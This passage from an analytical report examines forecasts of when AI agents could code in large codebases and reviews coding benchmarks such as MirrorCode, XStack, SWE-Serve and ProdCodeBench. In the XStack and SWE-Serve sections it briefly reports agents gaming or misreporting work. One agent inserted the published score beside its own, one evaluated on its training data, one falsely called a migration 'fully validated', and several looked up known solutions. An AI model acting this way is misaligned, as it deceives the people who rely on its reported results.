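| Start from 5,000 and 10,000 lines | 8× | 9 | 4.5 |
| Only the length of the files matters | 25× | 13.9 | 7 |

All of these results fall within Lifland's range. Even with the lower starting point and no weight on modified lines, the estimate is about 8.5 months, less than FutureSearch's 11. To get a longer estimate, a forecaster has to reject the halving or the extrapolation, not just correct the arithmetic.

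Both counts rise together in METR's tasks, so the data can't show which of them makes the work harder or how much weight each should get. The data are even less informative about a case in which one count doubles and the other grows 25-fold.

The two sides may not have been estimating the same thing either. In the appendix, FutureSearch refers to a 100,000-line requirement and criticises an estimate of four months with a factor of two for uncertainty. The published version has a 500,000-line requirement, and Lifland's estimate in it is three months with a factor of six. FutureSearch was probably responding to an earlier draft. Schwarz later used the 500,000-line figure when he explained the same 11-month estimate, so it isn't clear whether the forecasters reconsidered it for the larger codebase.

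A more basic problem is that the milestone counts lines in modified files. This is a poor guide to the size of a repository because it leaves out every file that the engineer reads but doesn't change. A five-line repair in a million-line repository might count as 400 lines, even if finding the right five took a week. Someone could edit every file in Megatron-LM, which has 269,000 lines, and still be far below 500,000. Ordinary production changes, such as those in SWE-Serve, are far smaller.

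The milestone's 500,000 lines also seem too many for a task that takes a person about a month. Reading them all in 160 hours would mean reading 52 lines a minute, with no time left to write anything. A person could finish in a month only by already knowing the code or by making mostly mechanical edits, such as renaming a function wherever it appears. Agents may be able to make mechanical edits easily at almost any scale. An agent could therefore pass this milestone and still fail at a small change that depends on understanding how distant parts of a system fit together.

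### What later models did with the step

In May 2025, Lifland wrote that he gave significantly more weight to the step-by-step method than to the forecast's other method, which extends METR's time-horizon trend. He thought it useful to model the missing abilities explicitly. His changes to the model that month moved its median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030, but none of the changes he listed concerned large codebases.

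By December 2025, the main forecast no longer treated the move to large codebases as a separate step. AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, published a new model that extends METR's trend until agents can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model adjusts the trend for growth in computing power and labour and for the help AI gives to AI research. The forecasters have to guess what time horizon would be long enough, and that guess has to include any allowance for large codebases.

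In the April forecast, Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six months on real work, measured against the best engineers. He raised this to 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. The increase accounts for poor feedback in real work and for human testers who are less skilled than the best engineers and new to the code. This twentyfold increase adds about 19 months at his median doubling time of 4.5 months, but there is no way to tell how much of that is due to codebase size.

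Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, said in December that he was unsure what horizon agents would need. He asked whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether they would need a horizon of 100 years.

The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was three to five years later than the old trend model's. AI Futures attributes most of the difference to better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The later date therefore doesn't mean that AI Futures has accepted FutureSearch's view of large codebases.

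### MirrorCode and large programs written from nothing

Nobody can yet score these estimates properly, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in 2025 that no existing benchmark could do so. METR's main measure can't reliably assess even the month-long tasks that come before the codebase step, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

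*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, provides some evidence about very long coding tasks. An agent must rebuild a whole command-line program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It gets the documentation, some example tests and an executable copy of the original, which it can run on any input to see the correct output.

The rebuilt program must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can check its work against most of these tests at any time, but Epoch AI keeps about a third hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing the answers to the visible ones.

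In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The agent took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command for editing dates, so they missed the benchmark's standard for a complete solution.

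Agents have also rebuilt larger programs. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl, a configuration language from Apple whose original code totals 61,000 lines. The agent's version may be much shorter or longer. Of the 25 programs in the benchmark, 17 had at least one perfect run.

Epoch AI warns that models had probably seen some of the original code in training. Memorisation may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised.

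MirrorCode supports part of Lifland's case. When an agent has an exact standard to work towards, it can now write a program about as long as the ones his month-long projects would modify, at far lower cost than a human. During a long run, it also has to return to thousands of lines it wrote earlier, after the surrounding software has condensed the record of that work to fit the model's memory. Clark sees the results as a sign that agents can orient themselves in unfamiliar software.

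But in MirrorCode, the agent learns what the original program does by running it from outside, and doesn't have to work out how someone else's code is organised. It chooses its own structure, and no other users depend on its choices. The agent writes every line of the finished program, whereas in the forecast's milestone the modified files contain 25 lines for every line that changes. MirrorCode therefore tests the kind of growth that Lifland considered more important, but not the kind that he and FutureSearch mainly disagree about.

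The exact reference also makes mistakes unusually easy to find, whereas an engineer who adds Muon to a training codebase has no finished copy of the new system to run. Partial success also means something different for a shared codebase. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that failed MirrorCode attempts typically still pass at least 90% of the tests. That is impressive for a program written from scratch, but a change that broke 10% of the existing tests in a shared repository would be useless to its maintainers.

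In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters said it wasn't clear how much harder it would be for an AI system to find and fix a bug that required changing 1% of a project's lines than to write a new project of the same length. MirrorCode has results only for writing new projects.

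## Benchmarks built from real machine learning repositories

MirrorCode has agents write new programs, but several other benchmarks start from an existing machine learning repository. The agent must add something to the code, make it faster or move it to different hardware. These repositories are "real" in the sense that someone wrote them for another purpose, but they range in size from nanoGPT, which isn't much longer than a RE-Bench script, to the much larger SGLang.

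### New features for small projects

MLOps-Bench, from researchers at Oracle, covers the work of keeping a machine learning system running, such as checking incoming data, recording how a model was trained and raising an alert when predictions drift. It has 212 tasks from 31 public repositories. The requests didn't come from the repositories' users or developers. A pipeline built on Claude models produced each task in five steps:

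1. It froze a copy of the repository and summarised its purpose, structure, and data, training and serving code.
2. It looked for something the repository lacked and wrote a request for it, with a business reason and the required behaviour but no implementation.
3. It wrote a reference patch, usually 150 to 400 lines in two to six files.
4. It wrote a second patch with a plausible mistake, such as computing a quantity one way in training and another way in serving.
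5. It wrote tests that accept the reference patch and reject the faulty one.

A task has about three fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behaviour and so fail until someone makes a correct change. It also has about four pass-to-pass tests, which check existing behaviour that the change must not break. The agent solves the task only if it passes every test.

Machine learning engineers reviewed 25 of the generated tasks and accepted all of them as genuine examples of this kind of work. However, they judged only the tasks' subject matter, and *MLOps-Bench* acknowledges that its tasks may be more explicit and self-contained than real requests.

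The Oracle team used 25 tasks to develop the pipeline and tested agents on the other 187. Each agent combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. OpenAI sells the Codex harness, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. Agents with the basic harness couldn't browse the repository freely or run tests and repair their work.

| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
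|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Basic, GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Basic, Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Basic, GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

Of the 1,299 tests across the 187 tasks in *MLOps-Bench*, 736 are pass-to-pass, which means the original code should already pass them. An agent that changed nothing would therefore pass about 57% of the tests and solve no tasks. Codex passed 68.7%, only about 12 points more. This suggests less progress than *MLOps-Bench* infers when it takes the gap between Codex's two scores as a sign of substantial partial progress.

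If every task had the same number of tests, Codex's unsuccessful patches passed an average of (68.7 − 31.2) / (100 − 31.2), or about 55%, of them. Some may have needed only a small repair, but as a group they passed no more tests than the untouched repository would have. The other five agents passed fewer than 57% of tests even with their successful patches included. They probably broke working code or stopped the test files from loading.

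The error analysis fits that explanation. For the three agents with commercial harnesses, the failed tasks divide as follows:

| Cause of failure | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code does the wrong thing | 56.8% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Failed or missing import | 20.5% | 20.0% | 34.7% |
| Missing dependency | 13.6% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| Missing file | 4.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
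| Syntax, configuration or timeout | 4.5% | 14.0% | 2.6% |

An import error can stop a test file from running, so one wrong path may make every test in it fail, including tests of features the agent never touched. The benchmark may also cause some of these errors, because a hidden test might import a new function by a name that the agent had to guess. For this reason, *AInsteinBench* (2025), a similar benchmark for scientific software, adds the names and arguments of new functions to its task descriptions. Reviewers for the Oracle team examined ten agent patches and accepted them all as valid alternatives to the reference, but this review doesn't measure how often the tests reject a patch that deserves to pass.

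Coding agents did best on monitoring and on end-to-end tasks, which connect several stages of a system, while several agents struggled with feature engineering (preparing a model's inputs) and serving. The strong end-to-end results are surprising if the main difficulty is coordinating distant parts of a repository, but an example task may explain them. The agent has to build a release process for a model that forecasts hospital waiting times, with checks on the data, the model's accuracy and its prediction speed. Much of this is new code that reads the output of existing code, so the agent can complete much of the task without changing difficult parts of the repository.

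The repositories are also very different from the code a laboratory uses to train its models. Seventeen of the 31 classify things or score risks, with subjects such as loan applications, diabetes and types of fruit. Seven more make forecasts or predict prices. Only two involve generative AI, and one of those generates images of handwritten digits. So agents did badly on small, fairly ordinary applied projects.

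### Changes to inference engines

Agents have done much better on SGLang, although it is a far larger system than most public research code. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 75% of SWE-Serve's tasks, and the weakest of the 11 models solved 35%. The models are newer than those in MLOps-Bench and the tasks are different, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. But it would be hard to explain the difference by repository size.

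SWE-Serve also measures how often a change works in isolation but fails in the complete system. For 19 of its tasks, the hidden tests include end-to-end tests that start a server with a real model and send it requests. Using each model's best setting, Williams and colleagues found that 45.9% of patches for these tasks passed every test, compared with 69.4% when they left out the end-to-end tests. So about a third of the patches that passed all the other tests didn't work in a running server.

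Removing any test can only raise a pass rate, so Williams and colleagues made a fairer comparison on 12 tasks. They removed either the end-to-end tests or the same number of other tests. Removing the end-to-end tests allowed twice as many additional patches to pass. Faulty patches passed the smaller tests especially often in a task that adds support for Gemma 4, a model that sends each token to a few specialised parts of its network. Of the 33 patches for that task, 16 passed all the smaller tests but failed to serve the model correctly.

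An engineer adding Muon to a training system could easily make the same kind of mistake, writing code that is correct by itself but wrong when the rest of the system calls it. SWE-Serve shows that this failure is common among strong agents, at least in serving, and that more careful testing can detect many of these faults on one GPU.

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests another kind of change to these engines, using 54 merged pull requests that had made vLLM or SGLang faster. The agent received the code from before the change and a description of the bottleneck, and had two hours to write its own improvement. To succeed, its code had to come within 5% of the speed of the human engineer's version or beat it. A language model also judged whether the agent had worked on the right part of the code, so that accidental improvements elsewhere wouldn't count.

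| Harness and model | vLLM: right place | vLLM: success | SGLang: right place | SGLang: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 33 of 39 | 18 | 12 of 15 | 4 |
| TRAE, Sonnet 4.5 | 31 of 39 | 11 | 15 of 15 | 12 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 28 of 39 | 8 | 15 of 15 | 12 |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 34 of 39 | 7 | 15 of 15 | 13 |

On vLLM, the agent that most often found the right part of the code had the fewest successes. This suggests that finding the code wasn't the main obstacle once the agent knew what to look for. The task description named the bottleneck, however, so these figures are weak evidence of how an agent would do if told only that the server was slow.

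The results on SGLang are harder to interpret. Three of the four agents did far better there than on vLLM, but Claude Code did worse. With the same model, Claude Code beat ByteDance's TRAE harness on vLLM and lost badly to it on SGLang. Fifteen tasks are too few to say why. The success rates are also out of date, because the models are from 2025. But both engines are large production codebases, so something other than size must account for differences this big.

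*AInsteinBench* shows a similar pattern in scientific software. Its 244 tasks come from six widely used codebases, including Qiskit for quantum computing and OpenMM for simulating molecules. Most are based on pull requests by the projects' maintainers, and in the rest, the agent must restore a module that the researchers removed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 44.0% of the tasks. The leading models opened or edited the files needed for a fix in over 70% of attempts, so they often found the right files but still failed.

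Agents did much worse on AMReX, a fluid dynamics framework in which the median fix involves five files. *AInsteinBench* attributes this to weak reasoning across files, although AMReX's problems are also harder engineering problems in general. Some failures came from breaking unstated rules that the code relies on, similar to the implicit invariants in SGLang. For instance, after one patch, a chemistry program no longer conserved the number of electrons.

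### Moving research code to other hardware

Two benchmarks ask agents to rebuild a whole repository in a different framework. Most researchers write in PyTorch and run their code on GPUs. JAX is a Google library commonly used to program TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A PyTorch model is usually an object that holds its weights and runs one operation at a time, while JAX compiles functions that receive the weights as input. An agent moving code from PyTorch to JAX therefore has to reorganise the program as well as translate it.

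*XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 PyTorch repositories, including nanoGPT, minGPT and the code for several well-known papers. The agent gets a repository and a TPU machine with no machine learning software on it. It has to install the software, fetch the data and write a JAX version that repeats the original experiment at full scale. The agent has no time limit as long as it keeps producing output.

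Grading has two phases. In the first, the researchers run the agent's code on a freshly wiped machine and compare the result with a target, usually the number in the original paper or documentation. They don't tell the agent which experiment they will grade. If the attempt fails, they freeze all the code except the script that starts the run, tell the agent which experiment to perform, and grade the agent again. This second phase lets an agent pass if it moved the code correctly but ran the wrong experiment.

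A result that reaches the target must also pass two judges, both GPT-5.6 Sol. One checks that the number came from training the right model in this run, and the other checks for cheating. Finally, the trained weights must load into the original PyTorch program.

| Agent | Reached target | Also passed both judges | Passed everything | Cost per attempt | Hours per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
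| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 80% | 75% | $92 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 45% | 45% | $16 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 40% | 40% | $1.90 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 25% | 25% | $1.60 | 12.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 20% | 20% | $14 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 15% | 10% | $2.00 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 5% | 5% | $0.50 | 0.6 |

Overall, the agents succeeded in 44 of 140 attempts, or 31%. Across the two phases, 102 results reached the target number and would have counted as successes if only that number had been checked, but the judges rejected 56 of them. In one rejected result, the agent had written the published score into its results beside its own. In another, it had tested a model on the data it was trained on.

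The figure of 56 somewhat overstates the problem, because 21 of the rejections were for rebuilding frozen code inside the starting script, which broke a rule of the second phase but wouldn't matter in ordinary development. GPT-5.6 Sol was used as the judge and was also one of the models tested, but the judges weren't obviously lenient towards their own model, since the cheating check alone cut its score from 70% to 45%. Cai and colleagues also checked many of the rejections by hand and agreed with them.

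Of the 110 attempts that failed the first phase, 27% ran the wrong experiment or an incomplete one. For example, an agent might train the right model but never run the main evaluation. Another 47% had faults in the migrated code, which crashed, never stopped or gave a worse result than the original. The judges rejected the rest. The second phase could help only the attempts with a wrong or incomplete experiment, and 16 more attempts satisfied the judges after it. Two attempts that had looked successful then failed because their weights wouldn't load.

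### Whether checking helps

Cai and colleagues read the agents' logs and concluded that whether an agent succeeded depended on whether it checked its work. Opus 5 ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a complete run of nanochat, a small chatbot project, would take a few hours, then submitted its code without attempting one. Muse Spark ran the full experiment on another repository and got a score far below the paper's, but still called the migration "fully validated".

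This is plausible, but Opus 5 may also be better at writing the code. Pass rates rose by about 25 points for every tenfold increase in cost, but with only seven agents, it's unclear how much of this came from careful checking and how much from more capable models. More time alone wasn't enough, since DeepSeek's agent spent longer on each attempt than Opus 5 and passed about half as many.

A second migration benchmark, *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a better test because the researchers kept the model and harness the same and changed how the agent checked its work. They built 63 tasks from public code for training and serving models. In 45 of them, the agent moves code for one of three fine-tuning methods from PyTorch to JAX. The other 18 use a small serving engine in the style of vLLM. The agent has three hours and one H100, and the researchers then run its JAX version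 on a machine without PyTorch.

They compare its behaviour with recordings from the original and calculate a reward between 0 and 1:

R = s<sub>spec</sub> × (0.5 s<sub>num</sub> + 0.5 s<sub>beh</sub>)

Here s<sub>spec</sub> is the share of structural checks that the code passes, s<sub>num</sub> is how closely single calculations match, and s<sub>beh</sub> is how closely whole runs match. Code that secretly relies on PyTorch scores 0. Otherwise, code that passed 90% of the structural checks and scored 0.7 and 0.5 on the other two measures would score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

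The researchers' reference solution scored 0.980. The best ordinary agent, Opus 5 in the open-source harness OpenCode, scored 0.676. The same model scored 0.649 in Claude Code. Of the three training methods, it did worst on reinforcement learning, scoring 0.538 compared with 0.854 for fine-tuning on example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs, so a small early difference can affect everything that follows. Opus 5 averaged even lower on the serving tasks, at 0.457.

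Feng and colleagues then gave Claude Code a routine called TwinHarness. The agent runs the old and new programs on matching inputs, finds where they first disagree, makes a repair and repeats the comparison. Two rounds of this raised the score from 0.649 to 0.723, whereas a second round of ordinary work raised it only to 0.658. In OpenCode, a second ordinary round lowered the score from 0.676 to 0.628 and worsened the results on 22 of the 63 tasks, compared with only two tasks when the second round used TwinHarness.

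Organised checking helps even when the model stays the same. It closed a little over a fifth of the gap between Claude Code and the reference solution, which leaves most of the difficulty unexplained. Like MirrorCode, TwinHarness needs a working original to compare with, which an agent adding something new to a shared codebase may not have.

The two migration benchmarks give conflicting evidence on how much hardware matters. Cai and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-5.5 to translate 12 small PyTorch repositories to JAX on the same GPU, and it passed 116 of 117 checks. They therefore argue that the low scores in XStack come from changing the framework and the hardware together. But the agents in T2J-Bench also worked on one GPU, and even Opus 5 fell well short of the reference. Only five of the 12 earlier repositories are in XStack, and the earlier set included simple teaching examples. XStack's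 harder repositories and stricter grading may explain part of the apparent hardware effect.

Moving code preserves an existing result. RExBench, by Edwards and colleagues, is closer to research because the agent has to implement something the original authors hadn't. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes it as 12 expert-written extensions to published AI papers and their code. These tasks resemble trying out Muon in a small script more than adding it to a shared system. With only 12 tasks, each one accounts for more than eight percentage points of the score.

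### How close these tests come to production

The benchmarks differ in the amount of code, the hardware and the origin of the task:

| Benchmark | Code the agent starts with | Hardware | Who wrote the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLOps-Bench* | Small applied projects, with no line counts given | One isolated workspace | A pipeline using Claude models |
| XStack (Cai and colleagues) | From several hundred lines to 10,000 or so | One TPU machine, with up to eight hosts in the published instructions | Researchers, with one prompt for nearly all repositories |
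| T2J-Bench (Feng and colleagues) | About 4,000 lines for training, 1,500 for serving | One H100 | Researchers |
| ISO-Bench (Nangia and colleagues) | vLLM or SGLang | H100s | Researchers, from merged changes |
| SWE-Serve (Williams and colleagues) | SGLang, nearly 300,000 lines of Python | CPUs or one H100 | Researchers, from merged changes |
| *AInsteinBench* | Six large scientific codebases | A few CPUs | Mostly project maintainers |

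T2J-Bench takes its training code from LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning library, but the researchers extracted 15 to 20 modules for each task and removed the heavy outside dependencies. The word "real" can therefore be misleading, because the agent works on code that people use but without most of the system that normally surrounds it.

A less obvious limit of XStack is that agents can succeed without moving all of a repository's features. The two largest repositories that any agent moved successfully were libraries, and the new versions were a fraction of the original size because the agents kept the parts needed for the main experiment and left out many of the other options. This was reasonable for the task, but in a shared codebase other people would be using those options.

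XStack is also the only benchmark in the table known to require agents to run one program across several hosts. In its eight-host setup, the agent has to install the software on every host and start the program on all of them at once. This tests distributed execution, though with fairly small repositories. SWE-Serve uses a large repository but never more than one GPU. No benchmark here combines a codebase the size of SGLang with a training job on many machines, as an agent would encounter at a laboratory.

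Each benchmark also freezes the code at one version, so the agent never has to merge its work with changes that other people make in the meantime. Developers on a project that changes as fast as vLLM would have to do this regularly.

### What the models may have seen before

All of these repositories are public, so a model may have read the code, and possibly the answers, during training. The benchmarks deal much better with exposure to the answers than with exposure to the code.

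In a trial run of SWE-Serve with internet access, all three models looked up the original developers' solutions. Williams and colleagues then blocked the public web and SGLang's repository, and checked the record of every attempt for forbidden searches. They also used only changes merged since December 2025, so models are less likely to have learned the solutions in training, though the newest models may still have done so.

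MLOps-Bench avoids the problem of memorized solutions by using a pipeline that generated both the requests and the reference patches, so no earlier solutions existed. Claude models wrote the tasks, which might have given other Claude models an advantage, but GPT-5.5 scored highest.

Migration benchmarks are more exposed to memorization. In XStack the agent never sees the target, but for most repositories the target is the number given in the documentation or paper. Knowing the number isn't enough to pass, because the code has to reach it again on a clean machine. But a model could remember someone else's JAX version of a popular program like nanoGPT. The rules forbid downloading such code but can't stop a model from recalling it. T2J-Bench's serving tasks draw partly on a public project that already runs vLLM on TPUs with JAX.

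A model's exposure to the repository itself during training is harder to avoid, and it matters for predicting how agents would do at a laboratory. A model trained on several versions of SGLang is already somewhat familiar with the codebase. It may know where the scheduler is and how the project names its tests before it opens a file. It wouldn't know this about a private training codebase unless the laboratory had trained it on that code or given it good documentation.

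Public benchmarks may therefore make agents look better than they would be in an unfamiliar private repository of the same size, though none of them measures how much better. Familiarity alone isn't enough, since no agent improved nanoVLM, a public Hugging Face project, and only one of seven improved a speed-optimised version of nanoGPT.

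## Benchmarks on very large general codebases

Benchmarks of ordinary software use larger repositories than the public machine learning benchmarks do. SGLang has nearly 300,000 lines of Python. The median task in *SWE-bench* (2023), a widely used test built from public Python projects, involves a codebase of almost 400,000 lines. Large companies have much bigger private repositories, and researchers at Meta have tested agents in the company's own. In all these tests, an agent has to find the right code among thousands of files and change it without breaking the rest, as an engineer does when adding Muon to a training library.

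These benchmarks leave out most of what is distinctive about training code. A web framework's tests usually finish within seconds and give the same result every time, whereas an engineer who changes an optimiser may wait hours for a training run and then have to decide whether a small difference in the loss comes from a bug or from rounding. None of the benchmarks below grades the outcome of a long training run, so high scores on them would be good evidence that agents can navigate a large repository, but not that they would notice an incorrectly averaged loss.

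### Requests from Meta's developers

*ProdCodeBench* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from sessions in which Meta's developers used an AI coding assistant. The developers work in a monorepo, one repository that holds the code for many projects. The code is private, so outside models haven't seen it in training. This makes the benchmark a better guide than tests on SGLang or nanoGPT to how models would perform on an unfamiliar laboratory codebase, even though Meta's software is different from a laboratory's.

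The researchers selected and checked the tasks in five steps:

1. They looked for sessions in which a developer made a single request and then merged the resulting change. They dropped any change that came from more than one session.
2. They removed requests that automated tests can't check, such as changes to documentation, and requests that mentioned the merged change by number, since an agent could have looked it up.
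3. They reversed the merged change in the current version of the monorepo.
4. They searched for tests related to the change, and an agent read the code to judge whether the change could affect each one.
5. They ran those tests several times with and without the change, and kept only tests that gave consistent results.

The third step is unusual, because most benchmarks restore an old copy of the repository. Meta's compilers and search indexes expire, some of them within days or weeks, so an old copy may no longer work. But the researchers excluded changes that they couldn't cleanly reverse because later work conflicted with them. The benchmark therefore probably has too few changes to frequently edited parts of the code, where integration is hardest.

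Two of the researchers manually checked samples of the automatic decisions. They agreed with 29 of 30 decisions about whether tests could check a request and 12 of 15 about whether a test was relevant. An agent that made no edits scored 0%, as it should.

The requests are less tidy than the task descriptions in most benchmarks. Developers wrote "GK" for "gatekeeper", Meta's internal name for a feature switch, and referred to earlier changes by number. They often wanted the agent to find an existing example and repeat its pattern elsewhere in the code. A new employee would need time to understand such requests, and an agent might too.

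### Two versions with different scores

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, three Claude models and one OpenAI Codex model solved between 53.2% and 72.2% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. The current version calls the method REAP and the benchmark Harvest. Harvest has 132 tasks, and five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them.

*How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article about the revised paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 57.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42.9%. The top three models differ by only one or two tasks.

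The lower scores don't mean that agents got worse. Haiku 4.5 was tested on both versions, and the lowest score any model got on the first was 53.2%, so Haiku 4.5 lost at least ten points when the benchmark changed. Jha and colleagues regularly replace old tasks with recent ones, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

Both sets of scores come from tasks selected in a way that favours the agents. Each task began as a request that led to a merged change after a single exchange with the assistant, which excludes requests that needed several rounds of discussion. In the first version, AI had written every character of about 65% of the merged changes, so some tasks mainly test whether an agent can repeat what a similar agent has already done. The revised paper says that its filters reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes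 to hundreds of tasks, and that these tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than usual.

The best model in the current version still fails about four tasks in ten, which is surprising given this selection. Some of the failures may come from flaws in the benchmark, since a developer might have had unsaved or uncommitted edits that the assistant could see, and the researchers haven't yet found a way to restore them. But the result is a reason to doubt that agents are already reliable in a private monorepo, even on requests of modest size.

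The same filters would remove much of the work on training code. For example, a fix to an optimiser might show up only as a slightly lower loss after several hours of training. No quick, repeatable test would fail before the fix and pass after it, so the benchmark would exclude the task.

### Tests, tools and written guidance

The first version of the paper reported that the models which ran tests and static analysis more often also solved more tasks. Static analysis looks for errors in code without running it. Jha and colleagues suggested that checking matters more in a private repository, where a model can't rely on what it remembers.

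Four models are too few to establish that explanation, though it is reasonable. Three of them came from one company and may have had similar training. A more capable model might also both check more and write better code. The current version no longer draws this conclusion. The TwinHarness experiment in T2J-Bench is better evidence that checking helps.

Jha and colleagues did compare two harnesses with the model held fixed. The basic one had limited search tools. The other resembled a developer's usual editing program, with about three times as many tools, including code navigation and error checks. Both models solved more tasks with the richer harness, and the difference between the models shrank. The models also spent their tool calls differently:

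| Share of tool calls | GPT-5.1 Codex, basic | GPT-5.1 Codex, richer | Opus 4.6, basic | Opus 4.6, richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching files | 48.5% | 11.6% | 31.4% | 13.4% |
| Reading files | 28.9% | 27.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Validating changes | 1.5% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

With the basic harness, GPT-5.1 Codex spent almost half its calls on searches and often reached its step limit before finishing. Finding the code was a serious obstacle for this agent, though much less of one with better tools. The richer harness also made changes easier to check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from navigation.

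The researchers also gave agents context files, which are notes by Meta's developers on coding conventions, build systems and common patterns. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 percentage points with the basic harness but slightly lowered it with the richer one. Apparently, an agent with good tools can find most of this information without the notes, so they just give it more to read.

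In the first version, context files helped most with programming languages for which Meta has many well-documented conventions of its own. Nearly half the tasks in the current version use Hack, a language that Meta developed. A laboratory could probably use context files to give an agent some familiarity with its codebase. But context files can't include unwritten assumptions like those that cause trouble for Muon.

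### How much of the relevant code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) records which code an agent reads and compares it with the code needed for the fix. This distinguishes agents that missed the right code from those that found it but made a bad change, which solve rates can't do. The benchmark measures recall, the share of the needed code that the agent read, and precision, the share of the code it read that was needed.

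Suppose a fix requires understanding 100 lines, and the agent reads 200 lines, including 60 of those 100. Its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its precision is 60/200, or 30%. An agent that read the entire repository would have perfect recall, but its precision would be close to zero.

The benchmark has 1,136 tasks from 66 public repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers favoured tasks that few agents had solved or that required edits in widely separated places. For each task, experienced developers traced and listed the functions, classes and data that the known fix depended on. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the listed code and checked whether it could write a patch that passed the tests. If it couldn't, other developers made their own lists and the group settled the differences.

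The lists contain an average of about 460 lines from four files, close to the total length of the files a typical RE-Bench solution modifies. So an agent may need to understand roughly as much code in a large repository as in a starter script, but in the repository it has to find that code first.

*ContextBench* compares five harnesses, all running GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, lets the model search with ordinary shell commands. Agentless retrieves code whose meaning seems similar to the request. SWE-agent and OpenHands provide special tools for moving through files, and Prometheus builds a map of how parts of the repository connect.

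| Harness | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68% | 71% | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 61% | 35% | 46% | 32% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 73% | 54% | 48% | 23% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73% | 40% | 47% | 20% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 72% | 34% | 58% | 20% | 51.2% |

The elaborate harnesses found at most 5 percentage points more of the needed files than mini-SWE-agent, and none found more of the needed lines. *ContextBench* concludes that they may be over-engineered. Prometheus solved the most tasks, but its 4-point lead over the simplest harness could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

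Meta's results seem to contradict this, since a richer harness clearly helped there. One possible reason is that shell commands work well in a public project of moderate size but return too many matches in a company's monorepo. Models may also remember roughly where things are in the public projects. The difference could also come from the error checks that Meta's richer harness offered in addition to search. The two studies don't show which explanation is right, but they give reason not to assume that a harness good enough for public repositories will be good enough for a laboratory's.

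The models differed more than the harnesses. With mini-SWE-agent, the results were:

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Drop between code found and code used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 0.44 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 0.43 | 36.4% |

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 found more of the needed lines than the other two models and also solved more tasks. GPT-5 looked at the code about six times per task and read about 119 lines each time, while Sonnet 4.5 looked about 14 times and read 30 at a time. Devstral 2 looked 22 times, read about 12 lines each time, and was the most expensive of the four.

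The column on code found and used is probably the most relevant to work on a training system. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. All four models left out some of the relevant code they had already read, and Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out much more than the others. An agent working on Muon could similarly open the file that cuts the gradient buffer and not realise that it matters. The measure is imperfect because an agent might use a passage in its reasoning but leave it off the list.

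Low precision is also less of a fault than it sounds, because the developers who made the lists already knew the fix. An agent, like a human newcomer, has to read some code just to rule it out. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

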